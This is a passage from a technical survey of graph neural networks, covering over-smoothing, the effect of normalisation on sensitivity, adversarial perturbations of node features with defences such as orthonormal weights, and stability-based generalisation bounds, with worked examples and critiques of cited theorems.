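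|x|² − (e·x)² = (|p|² − (e·p)²) + (|q|² − (e·q)²) + 2(e·p)(e·q).

All three terms on the right are non-negative because e has no negative entries. The first is the squared distance after ReLU, so ReLU cannot increase the distance. Oono and Suzuki show with a two-node example that the proof fails if e has entries of both signs.

On the path, λ = 1/2. With s = 1.5, sλ = 0.75, and ten layers reduce the distance to at most 5.6 per cent of its initial value. With s = 3, sλ = 1.5, and the theorem does not guarantee that the distance shrinks. If s is below 1, all features approach zero, including the leading pattern, so the interesting range is from 1 up to 1/λ.

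That range is tiny on real citation graphs. *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* (Cong et al., 2021) reports the following values of λ for these graphs and for the random graphs in Oono and Suzuki's experiments.

| Graph | λ | Condition on s |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.9964 | below 1.0036 |
| Citeseer | 0.9987 | below 1.0013 |
| Pubmed | 0.9905 | below 1.0096 |
| Random graph, each node linked to 10% of the others | 0.195 | below 5.1 |
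| Random graph, each node linked to 50% of the others | 0.063 | below 15.9 |

Even with s = 1, the bound for Cora takes about 190 layers to halve. It follows the pattern that decays most slowly, typically a difference between two loosely connected regions. Differences between close neighbours can vanish much sooner.

To test the condition on a real dataset, Oono and Suzuki added random edges to Cora until 1/λ rose to 1.11. Networks with s above that threshold were more accurate than those below it in almost all configurations. When they trained a three-layer network, s did not fall into the range where the theorem predicts collapse. The added edges also show a limitation of the largest eigenvalue as a measure of robustness, since it stayed at 1 while λ fell from 0.996 to about 0.90.

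Nodes can become indistinguishable even when the product sλ is above 1. If every weight matrix on the path is twice the identity, the difference between the end nodes keeps its size, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. But the leading pattern doubles in every layer, so the difference halves relative to the total. To preserve information, the weights must enlarge some feature combinations more than others.

### What later work changed

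Cong and colleagues argue that the condition rarely holds in trained networks, because real graphs are sparse and the largest singular value of the weights usually exceeds 1. As they added layers, the distance to the leading subspace fell in untrained GCNs but rose in trained ones. They also measured distances between nodes relative to the overall size of the features, which removes the doubling problem just described. By this measure, trained weights separated the classes more with depth. They attribute the poor accuracy of deep GCNs mainly to overfitting.

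They also worked out the corresponding factor for other designs. In the table, H₀ is the input to the first propagation step, B is a learned bias and α is between 0 and 1.

| Network | Layer | Factor per layer | Does the bound guarantee collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGC, with no weights or activations between steps | PH | λ | yes |
| GCN | σ(PHW) | sλ | if sλ < 1 |
| GCN with bias | σ(PHW + B) | sλ, down to a floor set by B | no |
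| GCN with residual connections | σ(PHW) + H | 1 + sλ | no |
| APPNP, which mixes the input back in | αPH + (1 − α)H₀ | αλ, down to a floor set by H₀ | no |

Features may still collapse even when no theorem guarantees that they will. *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs* (Scholkemper, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that two methods prevent complete collapse in networks without activations. With random weights, feeding the initial features into every layer keeps the features a minimum distance from any one-dimensional subspace, with high probability. The other method is batch normalisation, which rescales each feature column in every layer. With k feature columns, the features then converge to the span of k leading eigenvectors of the propagation matrix after its column means are subtracted, instead of the span of one, but patterns with smaller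 eigenvalues still fade.

Scholkemper and colleagues note that over-smoothing occurs before training begins and leaves gradients close to zero, so a deep network may never learn the weights that would undo it. This fits Cong and colleagues' finding that features collapse in untrained networks but not in trained ones. In 20-layer GCNs, batch normalisation raised accuracy from 46.0 to 84.0 per cent on Cora, and from 6.0 to 56.7 per cent on ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation graph. The same networks at their ordinary depth reached 85.2 and 68.3 per cent, so the extra layers became trainable but did not improve accuracy. In a 20-layer GIN, whose propagation matrix has no degree normalisation, batch normalisation raised accuracy on Cora only from 28.2 to 31.4 per cent. GIN differs from GCN in other ways, but the result suggests that normalising the features does not replace normalising the matrix.

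### Normalisation layers

Degree normalisation happens once, before training, and depends only on the graph, so the resulting P is a fixed matrix with a known spectrum. A batch normalisation layer instead works on the features inside the network, subtracting each feature's mean over the batch (here, the nodes) and dividing by its standard deviation. Since the divisor depends on the features, the layer does not multiply by a fixed matrix, and the eigenvalues of P do not limit how much the layer can enlarge a change.

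Verma and Zhang call batch normalisation crucial for multilayer networks. Their one-layer theorem assumes input features of length 1, which preprocessing can ensure. In a deeper network, the features passed between layers may not have length 1, so Verma and Zhang recommend normalisation layers to restore the assumption. They do not support this recommendation with a multilayer theorem.

Batch normalisation does not fully restore the assumption either, because it fixes the spread of each feature across all nodes, while the proof requires a limit on the features around each node. If a feature is 1 at one node and 0 at all others, standardising it gives that node a value of √(n − 1), which is about 52 on a graph the size of Cora. Rescaling each node's vector to length one, as GraphSAGE does, gives a limit that does not depend on the size of the graph.

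Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that batch normalisation can make a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, grow exponentially with depth. Their main theorem covers networks without a graph, activations or mean subtraction, and appendices extend it to ReLU and to mean subtraction. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths, and the growth comes from their interaction with normalisation.

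A small example shows the mechanism. The rows are two samples, the columns are two features, and normalisation scales each column to length one.

```
X =  1  1        Y =  1  1        W =  0.8   0.6
     0  0.01          0  0             0.6  -0.8

XW =  1.4    -0.2       YW =  1.4  -0.2
      0.006  -0.008           0     0
```

The inputs X and Y differ by 0.01. Multiplying by W leaves the total difference at 0.01, but the second column now has a length of only about 0.2. Scaling it to length one enlarges its part of the difference fivefold, so the outputs differ by 0.04. A second layer with suitable orthogonal weights raises the difference to about 0.15. Y has rank one, meaning that its columns are multiples of each other, and X is close to a rank-one matrix. Soleymani and colleagues use such pairs in their proof. They also show that such a network can classify an input with a clear margin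 yet change its decision after an exponentially small perturbation.

This is a worst case. For random nearby pairs of inputs, the median and 95th percentile of the measured ratio stayed nearly flat as depth increased. The theorem also applies to layers that compute their divisors from the current batch. Trained networks commonly use averages stored during training, which turn the layer into a fixed scaling and remove this particular mechanism.

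The theorem is consistent with Verma and Zhang's, which assumes features of limited size. Batch normalisation does limit the total size of each column. Soleymani and colleagues measure how far apart the outputs can be for two close inputs, and this distance can be large relative to the input difference even if both outputs have limited size. Their results are in tension with the proposed extension to several layers, because a multilayer version of Verma and Zhang's proof would have to control how the output changes when the weights change, and Soleymani and colleagues prove that this sensitivity can also grow exponentially.

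Nobody has yet proved a version of this result for connected graphs, where propagation shrinks some of the differences that normalisation enlarges. Over-smoothing gives reason to expect the mechanism to matter there, because it produces features close to rank one, and normalisation amplifies small differences most when features are in that state. The same amplification lets batch normalisation keep the nodes of a deep network distinguishable, but it enlarges differences introduced by an attacker as well as useful ones.

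## Sensitivity to changes in node features

For a network without normalisation layers, the norms of P and of the weight matrices limit how far an edit to the node features can move the output. Such an edit leaves the edges, and therefore P, unchanged. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (2021) separates this case from changes to the graph, and gives the example of a control system in which engineers know the communication network well but the sensors may be noisy or badly calibrated.

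### The bound, layer by layer

We run a trained network once on the features X and once on X + Δ, and track the difference between the two runs. We measure the size of Δ by |Δ|, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same measure for its Lipschitz constants.

Suppose the two runs differ by E before a layer σ(PHW). Multiplying by P turns E into PE. Since P acts on each feature column separately, |PE| is at most ‖P‖ · |E|. The weight matrix acts on each node's row separately and enlarges the difference by at most its own spectral norm, ‖W‖. The activation, if it is a ReLU, never moves two numbers further apart. One layer therefore multiplies the difference by at most ‖P‖ · ‖W‖, and K layers give

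|f(X + Δ) − f(X)| ≤ ‖P‖^K · ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖ · |Δ|.

The factor multiplying |Δ| is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For a three-layer network on the star with nine leaves, where A has a spectral norm of 3, the graph contributes a factor of 3³ = 27 to this bound. With symmetric normalisation, it contributes a factor of 1.

A network can reach the factor of 27 if every node has one positive feature, every weight is 1, and the change is 3 at the hub and 1 at each leaf. Each multiplication by A then triples the change, and the ReLUs do not alter it because every value is positive.

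### The influence of one node on another

The same steps give a bound for single nodes. Let δ_v be the length of the change to node v's feature vector. After one layer, node u's representation changes by at most ‖W‖ · Σ_v |P_uv| δ_v. If no node's features change by more than ε, this is at most ‖W‖ · ‖P‖_∞ · ε, where ‖P‖_∞ is the maximum absolute row sum of P. After K layers, no node's representation changes by more than ‖P‖_∞^K · ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖ · ε.

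Replacing the sum with its largest possible value in every layer wastes information. If P has no negative entries, as with the adjacency matrix and its normalised versions, we can keep the sum and repeat the step K times:

change at node u ≤ ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖ · Σ_v (P^K)_uv δ_v.

The entry (P^K)_uv limits the influence of node v on node u. It is the sum, over all K-step walks from u to v, of the product of the entries of P along each walk. In a two-layer GCN on the three-node path, the entries for node 1 are 0.42 for itself, 0.34 for node 2 and 0.17 for node 3. A change in node 3's features therefore reaches node 1 at no more than a sixth of its original size, before the effect of the weight matrices.

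The finer bound also improves the bound on total length, because ‖P^K‖ can replace ‖P‖^K even with activations between the layers. On the star with three layers, ‖P^K‖ is much smaller than ‖P‖^K for some matrices.

| Matrix | ‖P‖³ | ‖P³‖ | ‖P‖_∞³ | ‖P³‖_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 27 | 729 | 81 |
| Symmetric normalisation | 1 | 1 | 27 | 3 |
| Random-walk normalisation | 27 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GCN matrix | 1 | 1 | 9.4 | 1.8 |

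If the network has no activations, the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of node u's output with respect to node v's input) is exactly (P^K)_uv times the product of the weight matrices. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) derives this for P = A + I and divides the size of each Jacobian by the sum of these sizes over all v. The weights cancel, so the share of node u's sensitivity that belongs to node v depends only on the graph.

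ReLUs complicate this, but a similar result holds on average. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li et al., 2018) studies networks that average over each node and its neighbours, and assumes that every path through the network is active with the same probability. In expectation, node v's share of the influence on u is then the probability that a K-step random walk from u ends at v. Symmetric normalisation changes only how the result depends on the degrees of u and v. In trained GCNs, the paper's heat maps of influence looked much like the random-walk probabilities.

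How much a prediction depends on any one node's features therefore varies with the structure of the surrounding graph. In a densely connected core, a random walk spreads over almost all nodes within O(log n) steps, so each prediction depends a little on almost every node. In a sparse, tree-like region, the walk stays near its start, and a few neighbours keep most of the influence.

For classifiers of whole graphs, *Tree Mover's Distance* (2022) also uses walks to bound the effect of changing one node's features. The bound is a weighted sum of the numbers of walks of each length that start at the node. In the star, 9, 9 and 81 walks of one, two and three steps start at the hub, but only 1, 9 and 9 start at a leaf.

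Low influence is not always desirable. An entry of 0.001 in a power of the normalised adjacency matrix protects node u from an attacker at node v, but it also stops u from learning anything useful from v. The survey *Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses a bound of the same form to explain why message-passing networks fail to use information from distant nodes. *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance* (2023) links such bounds to effective resistance, a quantity from electrical networks that is low when many short paths join two nodes. Pairs with low resistance can influence each other more.

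### The exact worst case without activations

The layer-by-layer bound assumes that every layer enlarges the same change as much as it can. In a real network, W_2 may hardly pass on the direction that W_1 stretches most. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) removes this slack by solving a simplified problem exactly. It drops the ReLUs from a GCN, so that a change Δ moves the output by P^K Δ W, where W is the product of all the weight matrices, and finds the Δ of a given total length that moves the output furthest.

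The argument uses the eigenvectors v_1, …, v_n of P, which are perpendicular because the GCN matrix is symmetric. Any Δ is a sum of terms v_i e_iᵀ, where the vector e_i describes how the features change along v_i. The squared length of Δ is the sum of the squared lengths of the e_i, so the attacker has a single budget to divide among the eigenvectors. Propagation multiplies v_i by the K-th power of its eigenvalue, and W stretches e_i by at most ‖W‖. The attacker therefore does best by putting the whole budget into the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, in the feature direction that W stretches most.

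For a connected graph, this is the leading pattern described earlier, with eigenvalue 1. The worst change therefore shifts each node's features by an amount proportional to √(d_i + 1), along one feature direction that is the same for all nodes and depends only on the weights. On the star, a worst change of total length 1 has length 0.60 at the hub and 0.27 at each leaf. At any depth, the worst change moves the output by exactly ‖W‖ times the length of the change.

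After symmetric normalisation, every graph contributes a factor of 1 to the limit on how much total harm a change in node features can do. The limit therefore depends on the weights, although the graph still determines where a change does the most harm.

The best place to change features is less sharply defined than the formula suggests. On Cora, the largest absolute eigenvalue outside the leading patterns is 0.9964, so a two-layer linear network passes on 99.3 per cent of a change along the next pattern. An attacker who ignored the degrees and used that pattern would have almost the same effect. If the graph has several components, the maximum is not unique, because using the whole budget inside one component works equally well. Degree matters more in graphs with a wide gap below the top eigenvalue. In the random graphs with λ = 0.195 from the previous section, the next pattern keeps only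 4 per cent of its size after two layers.

### Tests with the ReLUs restored

Mafi and colleagues applied their solution to ordinary two-layer GCNs with ReLUs. The change to the node features had a total length of 10 over the whole graph. On Cora, this averages about 0.2 per node and equals the length of a change that flips 100 word entries. They tried both signs and kept the more harmful one. The table gives the resulting accuracy losses in percentage points. The gradient attacks follow the derivative of the loss to find a harmful change, taking either forty steps or one.

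| Dataset | Accuracy before | Exact linear solution | Same feature direction, random node pattern | Gradient attack, 40 steps | Gradient attack, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 17.2 | 1.5 | 23.0 | 16.0 |
| Citeseer | 74.6 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Cora-ML | 85.5 | 57.4 | 11.2 | 76.2 | 50.0 |
| Pubmed | 86.1 | 43.7 | 11.1 | 64.1 | 47.8 |

With a random feature direction, the damage was at most 0.1 points on every dataset, however well the nodes were chosen, so the feature direction is essential. The role of degree is harder to read from the table, because a random node pattern has random signs and neighbours' changes partly cancel when the network mixes them. Pushing every node by the same amount in the same direction is a better comparison. This was only 3 to 10 points less harmful than the √degree pattern, so on Cora-ML it still did at least 47 points of damage, compared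 with 57 for the √degree pattern. Most of the damage on Cora-ML therefore comes from pushing all nodes the same way, and scaling the push by √degree adds a little.

The forty-step attack did more damage than the exact solution on all four datasets, and the single-step attack did more on two of them. This is not surprising, since the exact solution maximises the total movement of the output, while an attacker wants to push as many nodes as possible over a decision boundary. Moving the output at a node that is already misclassified, or very safely classified, does not help the attacker.

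The linear solution did better on Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, three web-page graphs in which linked nodes usually belong to different classes. The average error rate under this attack was 6.5 to 11.9 points higher than under the best gradient attack. For these graphs, Mafi and colleagues report a largest eigenvalue of 2.23 to 2.30 for the normalised matrix, although by their theorem it should be 1. They may have kept the links directed and reported the largest singular value instead. If so, the theorem's formula for the node pattern would not apply.

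They also solved a version for an attacker with a single target t. The best node pattern is then the column of P^K for t, which is again the per-node influence, and the best feature direction is the one that most favours the runner-up class. With five changed words per target on Cora, this attack succeeded on 23.0 per cent of targets, against 19.5 per cent for Nettack, a standard greedy attack. It took 5 milliseconds per target, compared with 352 for Nettack. In that test the attacker could change only the target's own words, so the graph did not affect which nodes were changed. When the attacker could change only the words of the target's neighbours, the success rates were 19.0 per cent for this attack and 16.5 per cent for Nettack.

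Mafi and colleagues state that the linear optimum, found by removing the ReLUs, is an upper bound for the network with ReLUs, but this fails when weights cancel. Take a single node with one feature x, a first layer that computes x and −x, and a second layer that adds them. The output is always 0 without ReLUs and |x| with them. The product of the two layers' norms, √2 · √2 = 2, bounds the change in output per unit change in x for both networks, whereas the norm of the product, 0, is a valid bound only for the linear one.

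### The scale objection

The norm of P alone gives no information about sensitivity, because the weights can absorb any constant factor in P. On the star, for example, the symmetrically normalised matrix is exactly A/3, so a three-layer network that uses A with weights one third as large is identical to one that uses the normalised matrix. The factors of 27 and 1 differ only because the constant is counted in P in one case and in the weights in the other.

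The objection is limited in two ways. On most graphs, unlike the star, degree normalisation is not division by a constant. Graph classification also applies the same weights to many graphs. With P = A, the three-layer factor is 27 for the star and 2.8 for the three-node path. Smaller weights lower both but leave their ratio unchanged, so a network with suitably low sensitivity on paths may be very sensitive on stars.

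The objection also applies to the weights. An edit changes a prediction only if it closes the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's. If a node's score vector moves by a distance r, the difference between two of its scores changes by at most √2 · r. So with a Lipschitz constant C and a margin m, no feature change shorter than m/(√2 · C) can alter the prediction. For m = 1 and C = 2, this distance is about 0.35. Halving the last weight matrix halves both m and C, so the distance stays the same.

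Mafi and colleagues use this argument against training with a penalty on the norm of W. They argue that the penalty shrinks the attack's effect and the margins together, so it doesn't improve robustness. That is true of pure rescaling, but training also minimises a classification loss, which rises when margins shrink. Combining the penalty with such a loss favours weights that achieve a large margin for their norm, as in support-vector machines. Whether this helps in a graph network has to be tested experimentally.

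Their alternative penalises how far the output moves under the worst linear change, which is recomputed at every training step. Under their own attack, accuracy rose from 16.0 to 41.3 per cent on Cora and from 15.4 to 33.2 on Citeseer, but only from 40.6 to 42.6 on Pubmed. They did not test the defence against attacks in other directions, so it may protect only against the direction used in training.

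On Cora, the same attack with the same budget left the undefended model with 65.4 per cent accuracy in the earlier test and 16.0 per cent here. The spectral norm of P was 1 in both tests, so it does not explain the difference. The data split differed, and possibly other details of training did too. These affect robustness through the weights, the margins and the scale of the features.

### Orthonormal weights and expected robustness

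Fixing the scale of the weights answers the objection more directly. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) forces each weight matrix to be close to orthonormal, so that its columns are nearly perpendicular and have length close to 1. Its spectral norm is then also close to 1, and the network cannot enlarge its margins simply by scaling up its weights.

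In every forward pass, they replace W by the result of a few steps of the form

W ← W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

A step changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Dividing W by its spectral norm first ensures that no singular value starts above 1.

They motivate the method with a new definition. The expected vulnerability of a network is the probability that a random change within a budget ε moves the output by more than a threshold τ. Their theorem bounds it by

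‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖ · ε · (largest sum of walk weights from any node) / τ.

The sum of walk weights is the row sum of a power of P, as in the per-node bound above. (The theorem counts walks of K − 1 steps, while the derivation above gives K.)

Despite its probabilistic name, the bound is a worst-case Lipschitz bound. The proof first limits the output change for every possible edit and then applies Markov's inequality, by which the probability of exceeding τ is at most the average change divided by τ. But if the limit is below τ, the probability is exactly 0, and if it is above τ, the theorem gives an upper bound greater than 1, which any probability satisfies.

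Another problem is that the theorem measures weight matrices by row or column sums, which can exceed 1 even when the matrix is orthonormal. For example, the orthonormal matrix with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) has a maximum row sum of 1.4. Measuring each node's change by its Euclidean length fixes this, because the per-node bound then needs only spectral norms, which are 1 for orthonormal matrices.

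A more serious problem is that their bound for GIN stays positive even when ε is 0 and nothing has changed, because it is proportional to B·K·d_max + ε, where B limits the size of the features. The row-sum argument instead gives (d_max + 1)^K · ε, which goes to 0 as ε does.

The experiments are stronger than the theory. The table compares the accuracy of a GCN and its orthonormal version after changes to the features.

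| Change to the features | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, scale 0.5 | 68.4 → 77.1 | 57.8 → 67.8 | 68.3 → 73.1 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Gaussian noise, scale 1 | 41.7 → 57.6 | 38.2 → 57.3 | 60.1 → 65.8 | 66.4 → 67.3 |
| Gradient attack | 54.1 → 71.1 | 52.3 → 65.6 | 66.1 → 72.3 | 67.5 → 68.1 |

On unchanged Cora, the GCN and the orthonormal network had accuracies of 79.2 and 78.8 per cent, so the weaker noise lowered accuracy by 10.8 points for the GCN and 1.7 for the orthonormal network. Rescaling a network's output scores does not change its predictions, so scale cannot explain these gains. The orthonormal network must have larger margins relative to its sensitivity. On ogbn-arxiv, the gain was below one point, but the ordinary GCN lost little accuracy there.

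It is less clear that orthonormality itself is responsible. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, describes the work as establishing a theoretical link between robustness and orthonormal weights, but the bound contains only norms. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm would lower the bound just as far. Orthonormal matrices might still do better in practice because they keep every singular value at 1, including those of directions that the classifier needs. Abbahaddou and colleagues did not test this rescaling, but they did test Parseval regularisation, an older method that only encourages orthonormal weights through a penalty. On Cora, it reached 72.9, 55.3 and 68.6 per cent in the three rows of the table, achieving about half of the gain in the first row and most of it in the other two.

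### Initial weights and training time

If the norms of the trained weights matter, so may the norms from which training starts. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, bound the final norms in terms of the initial ones. Let W_0 be a layer's initial weight matrix, W_* the optimum that gradient descent approaches, η the step size and β a limit on how fast the gradient can change. The gradient at W is at most β times the distance from W to W_*, so one step gives

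‖W_(t+1)‖ ≤ (1 + ηβ)‖W_t‖ + ηβ‖W_*‖.

If ηβ is at most 1, the weight norm after T training steps is at most 2^T‖W_0‖ + 2^(T+1)‖W_*‖. Replacing each ‖W_i‖ in the feature bound with this expression gives a limit that grows with the initial weights and the number of training steps.

The factor 2^T is far too large to be useful. Ennadir and colleagues use 300 epochs in their experiments, and 2^300 has 91 digits. They point out that (1 + ηβ)^T can replace 2^T and is roughly 1 + Tηβ for a small step size. The approximation is accurate only when Tηβ is also small. With ηβ = 0.01 and T = 300, the exact factor is 19.8, but the approximation gives 4. Anyone who has the trained network can avoid the issue by computing the norms of its weights directly.

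The bound can also overstate the harm from longer training. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is everywhere above some positive minimum, the influence of the initial weights shrinks with every step and only the optimum matters. Neural-network losses are not strongly convex in general, so real training lies somewhere between this case and the worst case that the bound assumes.

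Experiments agree with the direction of the effect that the theory predicts. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs on Cora and Citeseer from Gaussian initial weights of different variances. A larger variance led to a larger loss of accuracy under attack, with gaps of 5 to 15 points between settings at the largest attack budgets. As training went on, accuracy on clean data rose and levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. These attacks changed edges rather than node features, so they support the claim about features only indirectly. The direct test attacked the pixels of handwritten digits from MNIST, using a network without a graph. Under the same attack, the best and worst initialisations differed by about 60 points of accuracy, although all had similar accuracy on clean images.

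These are differences in accuracy, so a change in the scale of the output cannot explain them either. In citation graphs, a likely mechanism is that training barely changes some weights. In a two-layer GCN, a word that occurs in no document within two links of a labelled one has no effect on the classification loss, so its weights keep their random initial values, apart from any weight decay. If those values are large, an attacker can change the output substantially by altering such word features, even though their weights contribute nothing to the fit on the labelled documents. Attacking only these words, with several initial variances, would test this explanation.

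## The largest eigenvalue and the stability of training

The bound on trained weights in the previous section grows by a constant factor with every training step. A factor of the same form appears in the analysis of how much a trained network depends on any one training sample. If replacing a sample hardly changes the network, the network cannot have memorised that sample, and its error on new data should be close to its training error. Verma and Zhang used this argument to connect the largest absolute eigenvalue of P to the generalisation gap. Their argument concerns changes to the training set, not edits to the input of a trained network.

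### Uniform stability

In *Train faster, generalize better* (2015), Hardt, Recht and Singer define uniform stability by comparing two networks trained on sets of m samples that differ in one sample. The training procedure is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two such sets and any test sample z, the networks' expected losses on z differ by at most ε. The expectation is over the random choices made during training, such as the order of the samples.

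Their proof that ε bounds the expected generalisation gap compares two networks whose training sets differ in one sample. Network A is trained on z_1, …, z_m, and network B is trained on the same set with z_i replaced by a new sample z'. A has trained on z_i and B has trained on z'. Because z_i and z' come from the same distribution, A's loss on z_i and B's loss on z' are equal in expectation. The expected training loss is therefore B's expected loss on z', while the expected loss on new data is A's expected loss on z'. Because the two training sets differ in only one sample, these expected losses differ by at most ε.

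Many other generalisation bounds measure a model's capacity, the range of functions it could represent. Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* that such bounds are pessimistic because they must hold for every learning algorithm, including the worst. Uniform stability, by contrast, depends on the algorithm in use.

Verma and Zhang write β for the largest change in loss when one sample is removed, so replacing a sample changes the loss by at most 2β. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

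generalisation gap ≤ 2β + (4mβ + M) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

The bound divides the term 4mβ only by √m, so it approaches zero only if β shrinks faster than 1/√m. Cora has 140 labelled nodes, and with M = 1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.10 even when β = 0.

### Two training runs

Verma and Zhang analyse a single layer σ(PXW) trained by stochastic gradient descent. Each step picks one labelled node at random and changes the weights by −η times the gradient of the loss at that node. A sample is a node together with its neighbours, since a single layer uses nothing else. For simplicity, each node has one feature, so W is a single number w. Let s_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j be the propagated feature of node i, so that the output for node i is σ(s_i w), and let g be the largest |s_i|.

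The loss and the activation have slopes of at most α_ℓ and α_σ. Both must also be smooth, meaning that their slopes change at rates of at most ν_ℓ and ν_σ.

Two runs start from the same weights and use the same random order, but their training sets differ in one sample. Let Δ_t be the distance between their weights after t steps.

- With probability (m − 1)/m, the procedure picks a sample that both sets share. The runs compute gradients at the same node but with different weights. The weight difference changes s_i w by at most gΔ_t, which changes the slope of the activation by at most ν_σ gΔ_t. The gradient contains another factor s_i, so the two gradients differ by at most ν_ℓν_σ g²Δ_t.
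- With probability 1/m, it picks the sample that differs. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions. Each has size at most ν_ℓα_σ g, so the step adds at most 2ην_ℓα_σ g to the distance.

Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

E[Δ_(t+1)] ≤ (1 + ην_ℓν_σ g²) · E[Δ_t] + 2ην_ℓα_σ g / m.

The distance starts at 0, so after T steps

E[Δ_T] ≤ (2ην_ℓα_σ g / m) · Σ_(t=1…T) (1 + ην_ℓν_σ g²)^(t−1).

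A weight difference of Δ_T changes the output by at most gΔ_T if the activation's slope is at most 1, and the loss by at most α_ℓ times that. This contributes one more factor of g. Finally, g is at most the spectral norm of P if the features in each node's neighbourhood have a combined length of 1. Writing λ for this norm, which for a symmetric P is the largest absolute eigenvalue, Verma and Zhang obtain

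β ≤ (ηα_ℓα_σν_ℓλ² / m) · Σ_(t=1…T) (1 + ην_ℓν_σλ²)^(t−1).

One step of the proof needs a repair because its smoothness assumption can fail. The assumption requires two networks to have equal loss gradients whenever their outputs have equal gradients with respect to w. In a network without an activation, the output's gradient is s_i for every w, but the gradient of a squared loss depends on w. Applying the product rule repairs the step and gives the same recursion, with α_ℓν_σ + ν_ℓα_σ² in place of ν_ℓν_σ, and α_ℓ in place of ν_ℓ in the other terms. This doesn't change the powers of λ or the growth with T. Yang and colleagues use constants of this form in their version for deep networks.

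### The size of the bound

If λ = 1 and ην_ℓν_σ = 0.1, the sum is 16 after 10 steps, 1,164 after 50 and about 138,000 after 100. If the constant in front of the sum is also 0.1, β is at most 98 after 100 steps with 140 samples. Bringing the full bound below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability would take about 450 billion samples. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for real citation graphs, even with a perfectly normalised matrix.

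Even when λ = 1, the theorem's bound grows exponentially with the number of training steps T. This is easy to miss in the short form, β ≤ O(λ^(2T))/m, because λ^(2T) stays at 1, but the factor it abbreviates is (1 + ην_ℓν_σλ²)^T. Normalisation slows this growth but does not stop it. With λ = 2, as for the filter D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) + I, the sum after 100 steps is about 10^15.

The exponential growth does not come from the graph, and it disappears when the loss is convex. Hardt and colleagues showed that a sufficiently small gradient step on a convex loss never moves two weight vectors further apart, so the growth factor is 1 and the uniform stability constant is at most 2G²ηT/m, where G is the largest gradient length. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) still treats this linear growth in T as the standard result for smooth convex losses.

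The convex result covers one useful graph network, a single layer with no activation and a logistic loss, which is ordinary logistic regression on the propagated features PX. Its gradients have norm at most g, so for g = 1, η = 0.1, T = 100 and m = 140, the expected gap is at most 0.14. The propagation matrix affects this bound only through g².

For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues avoid exponential growth by shrinking the step size as 1/t. Growth factors of 1 + 0.1/t multiply to about 1.7 over 100 steps, compared with 13,781 for a constant factor of 1.1. They also use the fact that the two runs stay identical until the procedure first picks the differing sample, by which time the steps are usually small. Verma and Zhang keep η constant, so they benefit from neither argument. *Stability of SGD* (2021) notes that the same techniques give an exponential upper bound for a constant step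 size.

### Neighbourhoods, features and ReLU

Vasileiou and colleagues describe the theorem as assuming that the graph splits into distinct one-hop subgraphs sampled independently. In a citation graph, neighbouring papers appear in each other's subgraphs, so the samples overlap. *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds that such dependence multiplies its error bound by the square of the receptive-field size, which is the number of nodes that can affect one prediction. *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks*, by Cong and colleagues, avoids the assumption by treating the graph as fixed, so that the only randomness is in which nodes have visible labels. It measures how much predictions change when a training node is swapped with a test node.

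Verma and Zhang's proof also sets the combined length of a neighbourhood's features to 1, whereas their experiments scale each node's features to length 1. In the experiments, g can therefore be as large as the maximum row sum of P. On the star with nine leaves, A + I has a spectral norm of 4, but if every node has the same feature, the hub's propagated feature is ten times as long as the original. The recursion then contains g² = 100 where the theorem has λ² = 16. Replacing λ with the maximum row sum makes the theorem valid for the experiments.

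If neighbourhoods have combined length 1, λ is a larger bound than necessary, because the propagated feature s_i is at most the Euclidean length of row i of P. For D^(−1) A + I, that length is √(1 + 1/d_i), which is at most 1.41 and so tighter than the limit of 2 used earlier to correct the random-walk argument. Anyone with the data can also compute g directly from PX. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) likewise has a theorem in which the error depends on the choice of P and on its product with the features.

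ReLU falls outside the theorem because its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny weight difference can change a gradient by a large amount. The theorem does cover ELU (with its parameter set to 1), sigmoid and tanh. Stability is harder to guarantee without smoothness. For non-smooth convex losses, *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) proves that the standard step size for a single pass over the data gives a useless uniform-stability bound, and that in high dimensions no better analysis can fix this. Taking more, smaller steps does help. Cong and colleagues apply a smoothness-based argument to ReLU networks after setting the derivative at zero to 0. This defines the derivative everywhere but does not remove the jump, so their argument does not cover ReLU either.

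### Measurements on a single layer

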